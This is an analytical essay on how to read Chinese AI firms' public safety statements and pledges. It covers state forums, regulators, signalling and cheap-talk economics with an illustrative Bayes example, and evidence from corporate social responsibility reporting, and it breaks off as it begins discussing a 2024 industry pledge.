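# How to read Chinese AI companies' public safety statements

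## Who speaks about AI safety in China, and where

Chinese AI companies often speak about the safety of their models in settings that the state arranges. Government bodies organise the largest conferences, a research institute under the industry ministry drafts pledges for firms to sign, and firms send staff to the official committees that write technical standards. Foreign governments, researchers and customers read the statements for signs of how seriously a firm takes the risks. This is hard to do well because a sentence from a company's engineer may have originated with the engineer, the company, the event organiser or a policy document, and it is seldom clear from the text which one.

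On 3 November 2026 Gao Xi, a research engineer at the start-up DeepSeek, joined a panel on open-source AI at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. In AI, open source mostly means that a developer releases a model's parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model and run it without the developer's filters. According to *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026), a report on the panel by the state news site Guangming Net, Gao called safety governance a headache. He said that open and closed models both carry risks, that opening a model may increase them, and that DeepSeek was exploring remedies such as analysing models and limiting some of their abilities.

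The event and the press, as well as the company, shape what readers learn of a company's views on safety. Gao's admission that his firm's own release strategy can increase a danger answered a moderator's question at an event whose organisers had chosen open source as the theme, and most outsiders will read it in a state outlet's summary. The summaries differ. In Guangming Net's *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (2026), a round-up of safety remarks, Gao credits the work to his colleagues. Jia (2026), in *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来*, a longer report for China Youth Daily, credits it to many model companies. Chen (2026), in *全球开源领军者的“中国之约”*, adds that the DeepSeek team will keep sharing its results. Zhang Chenhao (2026), in *高熙：人工智能的竞赛中，真正的对手是时间*, reports Gao's hopes for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI on a par with people) but leaves out safety. Depending on which report they read, readers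 may therefore take the same remark for a company's plan or for an observation about the industry, or may not see it at all.

### The firms

Five of the companies are large groups with other businesses. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, develops the Qwen models. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and makes the Hunyuan models, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao. Huawei, which sells telecoms equipment and AI chips, trains the Pangu models. The start-ups are DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

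The companies' positions differ, and this affects what they say. Alibaba has released more than 470 Qwen models openly, with over four billion downloads by Jia's figures, so it would lose a lot from a rule against open release. DeepSeek became a national symbol after it released its R1 model in January 2025. Within weeks its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had met both Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). ByteDance has a mass-market app in China, so consumer rules affect it first. It has also set up a new safety department, according to Wagner and Lindblad in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

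### The bodies around them

| Body | What it is | Its part in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Internet regulator, and also the office of a Communist Party commission | Writes most of the binding AI rules and takes the filings |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | The industry ministry | Promotes the sector; oversees CAICT |
| CAICT (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) | Research institute under the industry ministry | Evaluates models, drafts texts for industry |
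| AIIA (Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance) | Association of AI firms with its secretariat at CAICT | Brings firms together, including for pledges |
| TC260 | National cybersecurity standards committee | Writes AI security standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| CnAISDA (China AI Safety and Development Association) | Network of existing institutions, launched in February 2025 | Represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes |

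The Cyberspace Administration began by managing internet content. Between 2020 and 2022 it expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms, according to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. That background helps explain why so much of what Chinese regulators call AI safety concerns what a chatbot may say about politics.

CnAISDA is the body foreigners most easily misread. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes as new government bodies that test models. Singer and colleagues found few signs that CnAISDA tests models itself, although CAICT and other members do. Its leaders credibly claim government support, but its exact relationship to the government is unclear, and it lists an address and telephone number at Tsinghua University. A link to CnAISDA is therefore weak evidence that anyone has examined a company's models.

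### The two state forums

A state forum is a conference that Chinese government bodies organise or sponsor. The Wuzhen summit, also called the World Internet Conference, began in 2014 and was first run by the Cyberspace Administration and Zhejiang's provincial government. Since 2022 its host has been a Beijing-based international organisation of the same name, whose first chairman, Zhuang Rongwen, was then head of the Cyberspace Administration. In Shanghai, the city government and several central ministries, in recent years including the Foreign Ministry, jointly host the World AI Conference. The event is partly diplomatic, and its full name is the World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance (Xinhua, *2026 World AI Conference concludes in Shanghai*, 2026).

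As far as outsiders know, the organisers have not made public how they pick company speakers, but the line-up offers some clues. In 2026 "open source" became a core term of the Wuzhen theme for the first time, according to Economic Information Daily (经济参考报), in *乌镇峰会“开源” 传递哪些声音* (2026). The three firms on the panel, DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax, all release open weights, and none relies mainly on closed models. The moderator was Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute that the provincial government set up with Zhejiang University and Alibaba. According to Zhu (2026), in *三问AI开放共生*, he asked why a firm hands over its best model, who is responsible for safety afterwards, and where AI is taking people. Speakers could answer freely within that framing, but challenging the framing itself would have been awkward.

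Eminent scholars, at least, can make alarming statements on these stages. Singer and colleagues quote the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, as saying at the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing "we are going to be eliminated". Yao runs no AI company, and Xi had publicly praised his scientific work, so a start-up's engineer may not have the same freedom. Still, the venue only partly explains why a company speaker stays bland.

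Firms have good reasons to attend the Wuzhen Summit. About 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions came in 2026, and an exhibition hall displayed DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026). Baidu, Tencent, JD.com and Xiaomi were among fifteen companies that won the organisers' Distinguished Contribution Award, along with the American firms IBM and AMD, according to Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026). Chinese firms also get to make a friendly public appearance before the officials who regulate them.

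### What anquan covers

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In the title of the Road Traffic Safety Law, it means freedom from accidents. One legal scholar, whose argument appears in AI Safety in China, suggests revising that law to deal with assisted driving. In the title of the Cybersecurity Law, it means protection of networks and data from attack. A recent revision of that law added a clause on AI. In the rules for chatbots, the word often means content security. Singer and colleagues describe the safety assessments under the 2023 generative AI regulation as aimed mainly at politically sensitive output. The word can also mean national security. A scholar of international relations at Tongji University has proposed treating existential risk from AI, the possibility that it destroys humanity, as a national security issue.

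A translator's choice of English words can make a firm look more or less worried about advanced AI than it is. CnAISDA's own name also differs between the two languages. The Chinese (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) literally means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", while the English puts safety before development and replaces "research network" with "association".

In diplomacy, Chinese officials can use anquan both approvingly and critically within a single day. *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (Tao and Yin, 2026) reports that Li Qiang promised at Wuzhen to respect other countries' "legitimate cybersecurity concerns". On the same day, the Foreign Ministry took a question about the "overstretched concept of security", a stock Chinese complaint about foreign restrictions on technology.

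The danger a speaker names helps show what kind of safety they mean. Gao spoke of malice that may come from people or from the AI itself. That is close to frontier risk, the danger that the most capable models help with cyber, chemical or biological attacks, manipulate people on a large scale, or escape human control. A bare promise to "attach importance to AI anquan" could be about preventing password leaks or censoring jokes about a leader.

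### Binding rules and voluntary texts

Because firms must obey some texts, what they say about them reveals little about their own priorities. The central one is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration's April 2023 draft required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard no developer could have guaranteed. According to the Carnegie history, scholars objected in print, firms lobbied quietly, Baidu most of all, and the final text was softer. Chinese firms can evidently influence rules, though they tend to do so privately.

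Under the measures, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must file it (备案) with the regulator, along with a security assessment. An app that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with the local office. Public products must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. By 31 October 2026 the regulator had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps on record, including 133 services and 224 apps added in the preceding two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration's (国家网信办) *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Because filing is a normal condition of doing business, a company that advertises it is telling readers that its product is legal.

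Later rules are narrower. Enforcement rose during 2026 because of rules on labelling AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). On 15 July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other agencies brought in rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Providers may not make dependence a goal and must remind users that they are dealing with a machine, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's (香港中通社) *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The reminder is compulsory after two hours of continuous use. A security assessment is due at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service passes 1,000,000 registered or 100,000 monthly active users, according to the blog *regulation of ai* at the University of Cologne.

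ByteDance told Doubao's users that its custom agent feature would end on 15 July because of "necessary product adjustments". Alibaba set the same last day for agent functions in its Qwen app, and Tencent had dropped a similar feature in June, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026). Given the rule's date, ByteDance was probably responding to the rule, though its notice presents the change as a product decision.

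China still has no general AI law. Policymakers have preferred small, targeted rules. The full AI laws in circulation are drafts written by scholars, a third of them from a group at Nanjing University.

Voluntary texts form the other group. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is advisory but detailed. Version 2.0 has more than thirty measures for developers, operators and users, and it encourages industry to regulate itself, as Geopolitechs describes in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. TC260 issued version 3.0 in September 2026. The 2026 Wuzhen summit ended with an action initiative on open AI that contains eighteen proposals and no penalties. Voluntary texts also include industry pledges, which companies sign together.

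Voluntary standards and binding rules overlap in practice. After the 2023 generative AI measures, the standards committee TC260 wrote detailed security requirements. These were formally only technical guidance, but they gave developers a clearer way to comply. A firm that claims to follow such a standard voluntarily may just be preparing its regulatory filing.

Much of the voluntary activity is state-guided coordination. Government bodies or their institutes bring firms together and set the subject and often the wording, and the firms then act or speak as a group. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, argues that even China's AI laws work partly in this way (Zhang 2024). In her view, the laws do little to protect the public and mainly send industry a pro-growth signal while coordinating the parties expected to speed up the technology's development.

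Firms may also agree without anyone's guidance. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, told the Wuzhen opening ceremony that Chinese AI firms had all chosen open source without prior arrangement (不约而同). The organisers had just made open source the theme, but Alibaba had opened its first Qwen model three years earlier, in 2023, so the state may have followed the companies on this point.

### Four jobs a statement can do

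Some safety statements are meant to show the regulator that a firm has met minimum requirements. Examples are a filing number on a product page and a sentence about completed assessments.

Company statements can also repeat official formulas (提法), fixed phrases that the leadership sets and official texts repeat, such as "secure and controllable". A speaker who uses one may still be making a point of their own. Feng Wen, MiniMax's chief architect, said at Wuzhen that open models had become the choice of users who want to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), a standard phrase of China's policy on technological self-reliance. She used it to make a commercial point, that companies and whole countries can make an open model their own by training it further on their own data.

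Much safety talk aims to reassure customers or foreigners. Fang Rong, who chairs the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, told the summit that the faster AI runs, the more it needs a seat belt, and listed the controls ZTE applies throughout a product's life. Some customers do want reassurance. Another panellist, John Higgins, said a friend who chairs a bank worries about open-source AI at the bank because nobody can be sure where a model came from.

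Finally, a statement can give the firm's own view. Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on Qwen, argued against a proposal to sort models into classes by ability and restrict access to the strongest. In Jia's account, he said that people may underestimate what today's open models can do, because better training methods could unlock more in a few years, and that remedies should come from outside the model, through laws and industry norms. He disagreed with a specific idea and gave a technical reason, which a speaker reciting policy would not need to do. The proposal would also hurt Alibaba, so his view may be sincere, but it also serves the company's interests.

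Most statements serve more than one of these purposes, so sorting a whole text into one category would lose useful information. Liu's appeal to laws and norms defended Alibaba's releases and was also agreeable to the regulators in the audience. Gao answered a question that the organisers wanted asked, reassured users of open models, and made an awkward concession about DeepSeek's strategy.

A reader therefore works through a statement sentence by sentence, in a fixed order. The first step is to judge how much any promise made under official pressure can reveal. The next is to identify who wrote and signed the text and which words come from official documents. The reader then compares the rest with the firm's work on standards, its statements elsewhere, and the tests and models it has published. If several firms said the same thing at about the same time, the last step is to find out whether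 somebody asked them to.

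## How much a pledge made under official pressure can tell

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how much a promise can reveal about the person or firm making it, mostly with examples far from AI. In their account, this depends on how much the promise burdens whoever makes it, and above all on whether it burdens a careless firm more than a careful one. Chinese companies' past behavior also provides a comparison. Since 2008 the authorities have pressed listed companies to report on their corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning how they treat workers, the environment and the public, and researchers have checked what those companies did afterwards.

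### Costly signals and cheap talk

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn what an applicant is worth before hiring them. The employer can see an applicant's education, so Spence imagined two groups of applicants. One group produces goods worth 1, and education costs them 1 per unit. The other produces goods worth 2, and education costs them 0.5 per unit. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 they would get without studying, so they don't study. A more productive applicant who gets 1.5 units ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do. The employer's belief that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct, although education makes nobody more productive in the example.

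This works only because education costs the two groups different amounts, which Spence calls a critical assumption. If it cost both the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Signing a voluntary pledge costs a careless AI company about as much as a careful one. Each spends some staff time, a legal review, and perhaps a trip to a ceremony. Both earn the same goodwill from the officials behind the text and avoid the awkwardness of being the firm that stayed away, so both sign.

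Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas AI companies are few and speak in public every year. A company that values its reputation might hesitate to make a promise it means to break. Reputation can therefore make a pledge informative, but only if somebody finds out when it is broken. Spence also notes that a signal can distinguish people by one quality but not another. How quickly a company signs may be good evidence of how much it needs officials' goodwill, but very weak evidence of how it tests its models.

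Economists call a message that costs nothing to send cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver whose action in response to the message affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more informative the messages can be. In an outcome called babbling, the messages carry no information and the receiver rightly ignores them. Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, explains that babbling is always possible, and that it is the only outcome if the sender wants the receiver to say yes whatever the truth is. A company that wants regulators and customers to accept its models, safe or not, is close to that position when it announces that it takes safety seriously.

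A company's comparison of risks can be more informative than a general assurance. Wolitzky discusses an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller's praise is uninformative because the seller always wants a sale. But the seller does not care which good the buyer takes, so a remark that one is better than the other is believable, and it raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic, a company that ranks its own risks, for instance by calling cyber misuse a bigger worry than mass persuasion, may give readers useful information even if its general assurances do not. This requires that the company not care which answer it gives. Wolitzky doubts how well the result holds up once the seller has even a slight preference, and in China some risks are politically much easier to name than others.

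Cheap talk also differs from what theorists call verifiable information, where the truth limits what the sender can show. A test result that an outside laboratory publishes under its own name is closer to verifiable information, because the company can choose the laboratory and the timing but not the score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change an estimate. The percentages in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that a firm takes frontier risk seriously, meaning that it would spend money or delay a product because of it. Suppose also that 90% of serious firms sign an official pledge when asked, and that 80% of the others do too. Out of 1,000 such firms, 270 of the 300 serious ones and 560 of the other 700 would sign. Serious firms would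 account for 270 of the 830 signatures, or about 32.5%, so learning that a firm signed raises the reader's estimate by about 2.5 percentage points.

Now suppose the firm lets outsiders test its models and publishes the unflattering results. If 30% of serious firms and 5% of the others would do this, then 90 serious firms and 35 others out of the 1,000 would publish, so the chance that a publishing firm is serious is 90 in 125, or 72%.

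The difference comes from the ratio between the two percentages. In the example, serious firms are only 1.125 times as likely as the others to sign, but six times as likely to publish bad results. It doesn't matter that most of the serious firms publish nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to things a firm fails to do. If it publishes no tests, the estimate falls only from 30% to 24%, since most serious firms do not publish them either. If it refuses the pledge, the estimate falls to about 18%, a bigger change than signing produces in the other direction. The 18% figure is somewhat doubtful, because a firm that turns down a ministry's institute may have a principled objection to the text, which the example does not account for.

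Changing the assumptions moves the results by quite different amounts:

| Assumption changed | Estimate after signing | Estimate after publishing unflattering tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 72% |
| Starting estimate is 10% | 11% | 40% |
| Starting estimate is 50% | 53% | 86% |
| Only 40% of the other firms sign | 49% | 72% |
| 15% of the other firms publish | 32.5% | 46% |
| 25% of the other firms publish | 32.5% | 34% |

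Readers who start with different views of how much a company cares about safety will still agree that its signature on a pledge is very weak evidence. It is more useful to debate how many unconcerned firms would take the same step. Publishing safety test results is strong evidence only while few unconcerned firms do it. If officials began to expect every developer to publish, publishing would lose most of its value as evidence of concern, although the scores would become easier to compare.

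Ten pledges from one firm are hardly better evidence than one, because the same pressure produces all ten signatures. If each pledge were independent evidence, the ten would raise the estimate from 30% to 58%. But a reader who knows that the firm signed one would already expect it to sign the other nine.

Readers can still learn something about the government from a pledge that nearly every company signs. If officials make the effort to get every large developer to sign a paragraph on model misuse, they want that subject on record, whatever the developers think of it.

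### What companies did when the state asked for reports

In December 2007 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges issued guidelines on corporate social responsibility reporting for certain groups of listed companies. Danqing Wang, a management scholar at the University of Hong Kong, describes the episode in *The Politics of Corporate Social Responsibility in China* (AsiaGlobal Online, 2018). The exchanges set no binding standard for the reports' content and no penalty for failing to publish one. The number of reports still jumped in 2008. Some companies covered by the guidelines never reported, and some that weren't covered did.

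Researchers who study such reports worry about decoupling, in which a firm adopts a policy or publishes a report for outsiders without changing its practice. Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian's *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China: Symbol or Substance?* (2014) examines this question using the CSR reports that about 1,600 listed companies issued between 2006 and 2009. Dependence on the government helped to explain which companies reported. Companies at higher risk of government monitoring were more likely to back their reports with real activity. The data end soon after the guidelines appeared, so they show only how companies first reacted.

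Marquis, Yin and Yang (2017), in *State-Mediated Globalization Processes and the Adoption of Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting*, found that corporate social responsibility reporting, an imported practice, reached two leading Chinese companies through political channels. Two companies are too few to show how common this is, but the finding is a useful caution for reading AI policies. A Chinese developer's risk policy might resemble a Californian one because the developer admires the original, or because a state institute recommended the format.

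*Whose Call to Answer* (Luo, Wang and Zhang, 2017) studied firms caught between two levels of government. Central agencies wanted corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports. Many provincial governments, which control the land and permits companies need, cared mainly about growth because it had long been the main yardstick for promoting officials. The sample covered around 2,000 listed firms from 2008 to 2011, of which 584 issued CSR reports, according to a 2021 summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. In provinces that put less weight on growth, large firms with links to the central government reported sooner and produced better reports. Similar firms in growth-first provinces also reported early, within two years of the guidelines according to AsiaGlobal Online, but their reports were poor. Reporting quickly satisfied Beijing, while keeping the reports thin avoided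 conflict with the province.

So reporting early was a poor guide to the quality of a company's report. The commission that supervises central state-owned enterprises also trained its companies in CSR reporting, so a polished report may partly reflect that training. One limit of the study is that a firm's ties to the central government are correlated with its size and industry, either of which might affect its reporting. Another is that Luo and colleagues graded only documents, so a company with a poor report may have treated its workers well.

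Chen, Hung and Wang (2018), in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, examined profits and pollution rather than the documents. From 2008, companies in two stock indexes had to publish CSR reports, but they did not have to spend money on the causes they reported on. The study compared these companies with companies not covered by the rule, before and after it took effect. Its method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule, so it attributes any later change in the gap between them to the rule.

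In data from 2006 to 2011, the reporting companies' returns on assets and equity fell after the rule took effect. Their sales fell while operating costs and write-downs rose (HKUST 2019), which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that companies had closed some plants and spent more on pollution control and labour. Pollution fell most in the cities with the highest share of reporting companies, where industrial wastewater dropped by 28% and sulphur dioxide by 24%.

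State-owned companies accounted for most of the lost profit, while other companies accounted for most of the drop in pollution. Chen and colleagues think state-owned companies spent more but less efficiently. Companies under closer government control put extra money especially into staff protection and public relations.

The pollution figures cover whole cities, so they are hard to tie to particular companies. Beijing also had national targets for cutting sulphur dioxide in the same years. If officials enforced those targets hardest in cities with many large listed companies, some of the 24% is due to the targets rather than the disclosure rule.

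Luo and colleagues found thin reports and Chen and colleagues found real cuts in pollution, but both studies can be right. The thin reports came from centrally connected firms in provinces that put growth first, while the clearest cuts came from firms outside state ownership. Even a thin report can also make a company more visible to regulators and campaigners, who can then press it to act.

### Answering a campaign

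Political campaigns put stronger pressure on companies than reporting guidelines do. In 2016 China's securities regulator told all listed companies to disclose what they had contributed to Xi Jinping's campaign against poverty. Companies that had been required to publish CSR reports since 2008 also had to include the figures in those reports. The working paper *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure* (Jiang, Kang and Liang, 2024) uses this difference between the two groups. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the label that has largely replaced CSR.) All the companies faced the same campaign and the same duty to disclose, but those with mandatory CSR reports had to display their contributions more prominently.

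Between 2013 and 2019 the companies on display raised their anti-poverty donations by about $500,000 more than the others did, or 7.5 times their earlier level. On average they also released 5,258 more tons of toxic pollutants than the others. Jiang and colleagues estimate that preventing the extra pollution would have cost each company between $0.68 million and $2.05 million, which is more than the extra donation. The companies' capital spending and research budgets did not change relative to the others', so Jiang and colleagues conclude that firms moved money within a fixed budget for good works, away from the environment and towards the cause officials were watching. The effect was concentrated in firms short of cash. The companies on display also received more government subsidies and more loans from state-owned banks.

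The regulator might have picked politically important firms, which would have donated more anyway. Jiang and colleagues tested this by looking at state-owned enterprises, which usually support political causes, and found no stronger trade-off among them. The two groups had also not been diverging in donations or pollution before 2016. These are reasonable answers, but the listed firms chosen in 2008 were not a random sample.

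Tencent and Alibaba, two of the largest Chinese AI developers, made large public pledges during a political campaign in 2021. On 17 August Xi told a meeting of the Communist Party's top economic commission that China should pursue common prosperity, a slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and encouraged companies and high earners to give more back to society. The next day Tencent announced 50 billion yuan for common prosperity programmes, on top of 50 billion it had set aside for social projects in April. On 2 September Alibaba, which the competition regulator had fined a record 18.2 billion yuan that April, promised 100 billion yuan by 2025.

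Even at 100 billion yuan, the announcements are weak evidence that either company cared about inequality. Under Spence's condition, a signal separates the sincere from the indifferent only if it costs the indifferent more or rewards them less, and a frightened company with no interest in inequality had just as much to gain from a large pledge as a sincere one. The sums and dates do show how exposed the two companies felt. Foreign reporters often called the pledges "donations", which made them sound more charitable than they were. Alibaba's plan included subsidies for small businesses and better insurance for gig workers, both of which are useful to a company that depends on small merchants and couriers.

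### The reporting rules now

China has since made reporting more strictly compulsory. In April 2024 the Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing stock exchanges issued guidelines that the law firm Linklaters describes as the country's first mandatory sustainability reporting requirements for listed companies. According to another law firm, Clifford Chance (2024), they apply to companies in four leading share indexes and to companies listed both in mainland China and abroad, and the first reports, covering 2025, were due by 30 April 2026.

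All 430 companies met the deadline. The state broadcaster's English version, CGTN's *China 2026 ESG report* (2026), put the 100% compliance rate in its headline. According to 每经网's *《2026中国环境社会治理发展观察报告》正式发布* (2026), more than 2,700 mainland-listed companies published a report. That is 49.81% of the total, nearly twice the share five years earlier. *2025年度中国上市公司ESG报告洞察*, from the business outlet Yicai, counts over 200 companies that reported voluntarily for the first time.

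Filing on time doesn't distinguish the 430 companies, since all of them did it. Their optional choices reveal more. A company that reported voluntarily, or that disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions when nearly a quarter still do not, has at least done something that others avoided. These choices don't show how good the reports are, however. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, surveyed financial institutions in four big cities about their readiness for the new rules and found uneven standards and a shortage of trained people. To help, the exchanges issued guidance on pollution, energy and water that offers standard methods without adding new duties, according to China Daily's *Mainland stock exchanges issue new sustainability disclosure guidelines* (2025). In January, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) added it to its existing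 guidance on climate change as three annexes.

The reports follow a format familiar abroad, with headings for governance, strategy, risk management and targets. But according to a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the same tools serve different purposes depending on the intended reader, and in China the main intended reader is the state. A foreign investor looking for a company's own priorities is reading a document prepared with officials in mind, and so is a foreigner reading an AI pledge.

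### What to expect from AI companies

The CSR research suggests that the earliest signers of an AI pledge will be the companies with the most to gain or lose from the central government. These would be platforms that regulators have already punished, suppliers to state customers, and start-ups that national leaders have singled out. An early signature is a fair measure of how much a company has at stake with the central government. A well-connected company that holds out, or one with few ties that signs before anyone pressures it, deserves more attention because it is unusual.

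Companies are likely to publish thin statements when the state wants two competing things. The firms in Luo and colleagues' study faced a central government that wanted reports and a provincial government that wanted growth. AI developers hear about safety from some officials and about speed and adoption from others, and if Angela Huyue Zhang is right that even the AI laws mainly send a pro-growth signal, the pressure for speed and adoption is stronger. Readers can check a pledge by noting its date and looking at the company's next major model. If that model comes out with none of the tests or limits the pledge mentioned, the pledge was probably decoupled from the work. Timing might explain one release with little to show, but it would be a weak excuse for a second.

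The anti-poverty study suggests a less obvious danger, that companies may move effort towards whatever officials check. Chinese regulators check mainly political content, filings and labels. If a developer has a fixed safety budget, each new content rule could take people away from frontier-risk work without any visible drop in safety staff or spending. An outsider can test this by comparing what a company publishes about content controls and about frontier risks such as cyber misuse before and after a new rule. Jiang and colleagues found a shift away from environmental protection, which takes years to show results, but not from product quality or employee wellbeing, which show results quickly. Frontier-risk work is more like environmental protection in this respect.

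Monitoring should change behaviour more than the wording of any pledge does, but probably only in the areas that the monitors cover. In the worked example, a serious chance of exposure would deter some of the unconcerned firms that now sign. If the share of unconcerned firms that sign fell from 80% to 40%, a signature would raise the estimate to 49%, a useful gain. Most of the leading AI developers are not state-owned, and in the study by Chen and colleagues, companies that were not state-owned produced most of the environmental benefit. That is a mild reason for optimism, provided somebody outside the company can see the results.

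### Where the comparison breaks down

That condition is hard to meet for AI. Chen and colleagues could look at sulphur dioxide in the air instead of relying on the reports, but an internal model test leaves no similar evidence outside the company. If a company checks whether an unreleased model would help someone make a pathogen, outsiders see neither the result nor any sign that the check took place. They can't distinguish a company that found and fixed a problem from one that never ran the test.

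Open weights help outsiders check a pledge because they can test the released model themselves. But these tests don't show what the developer knew before release, which models it chose not to release, or what it runs only for its own staff. A bad result also doesn't show whether the developer missed the problem or saw it and released the model anyway.

Luo and colleagues had around 2,000 companies to compare, but China has roughly ten leading AI developers. With so few, an apparent pattern among early signers could easily be chance, and outsiders can at most compare a company with its own past or with a close rival. They also have no steady series of harms to track. Factories pollute every day, but a developer that neglects the risk of losing control of a model may go years without an incident.

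Chen and colleagues read CSR spending as a cost to shareholders that companies would not have taken on by themselves. AI developers, by contrast, have selfish reasons to be careful, because a model that attacks its maker's systems or ruins a customer's business is bad for the maker too. Some of the people who build these models may also be worried about them. These are reasons to start above 30%, but they don't make a signature more informative, since unconcerned firms will still sign.

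## Finding out who wrote a pledge and who signed it

Readers can learn little about a firm from its signature on an official pledge. The accompanying announcement is usually more informative, because the officials who write it tend to name the body that brought the firms together, the body that led the drafting, and sometimes the government document that the pledge carries out. Chinese and English headlines often leave out these details.

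Five questions recover most of it:

1. Who convened the firms? Look for 组织 (organise) or 指导 (guide) in the Chinese.
2. Who drafted the text? The usual words are 起草 (draft) and 牵头 (take the lead).
3. Who signed? A signatory (签署方) agreed to the text. A founding organisation (发起单位) helped launch it, and may or may not have written any of it.
4. What do the signatories promise, and by what date?
5. Who checks, and what happens to a firm that breaks its promise?

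### The 2019 draft and the internet pledge before it

Self-discipline pledges are older than China's AI industry. In 2002 the Internet Society of China, a state-linked association, launched one for internet companies. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), an American government body, provides an English text, *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002). Article 1 bases the pledge on an official slogan about vigorously developing the internet while avoiding its harms. Signatories promised not to spread content that might endanger state security or social stability. Yahoo signed that year, and Human Rights Watch criticised it for doing so.

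The association still uses the format. In July 2026 it released a pact on how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, should handle personal data. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, were among the first 31 signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

AIIA published the first well-known pledge for the AI industry, a draft joint pledge (公约), on 31 May 2019 and invited comments until 30 June. *Translation* (2019), from the American think tank New America, has all eighteen articles in English. Its introduction calls AIIA "pseudo-official" because institutions led by CAICT had set it up. Article 18 of the pledge makes AIIA responsible for writing, revising and interpreting it.

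Nobody had signed the draft. AIIA had more than 250 ordinary members, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei were among its 29 vice-chairs, but New America could not tell whether all the members would sign a final version. Inferring from Tencent's role as vice-chair that it had made a safety promise in May 2019 would have been a mistake.

When a clause goes against a firm's obvious interest, someone else probably wrote it. Under Article 12, for example, signatories would strive to break "data islands and platform monopolies". Alibaba and Tencent had more to lose from that than almost anyone, and Alibaba received a record competition fine less than two years later.

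The promises are broad. Under Article 5, firms would ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, an early expression of concern about losing control of AI. Under Article 15, they would obey the law, which they were already required to do. The pledge sets no dates or penalties, and Article 16 only encourages firms to accept society's supervision.

A pledge like this can still matter later. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that AIIA's work has tended to foreshadow regulation. He says the pledge and the recommendations of AIIA working groups in 2019 and 2020 formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This is more plausible for the working groups' recommendations than for the pledge, whose 2019 draft has general articles on explainable algorithms and discrimination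 but nothing specific about recommendation systems or faked video.

### What seventeen firms signed in December 2024

Five years later, AIIA produced another pledge, shorter and this time with a list of signatories. The full English version is the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories write as "we" and the text doesn't name a drafter, but Singer credits CAICT with announcing the commitments and AIIA with leading the effort.

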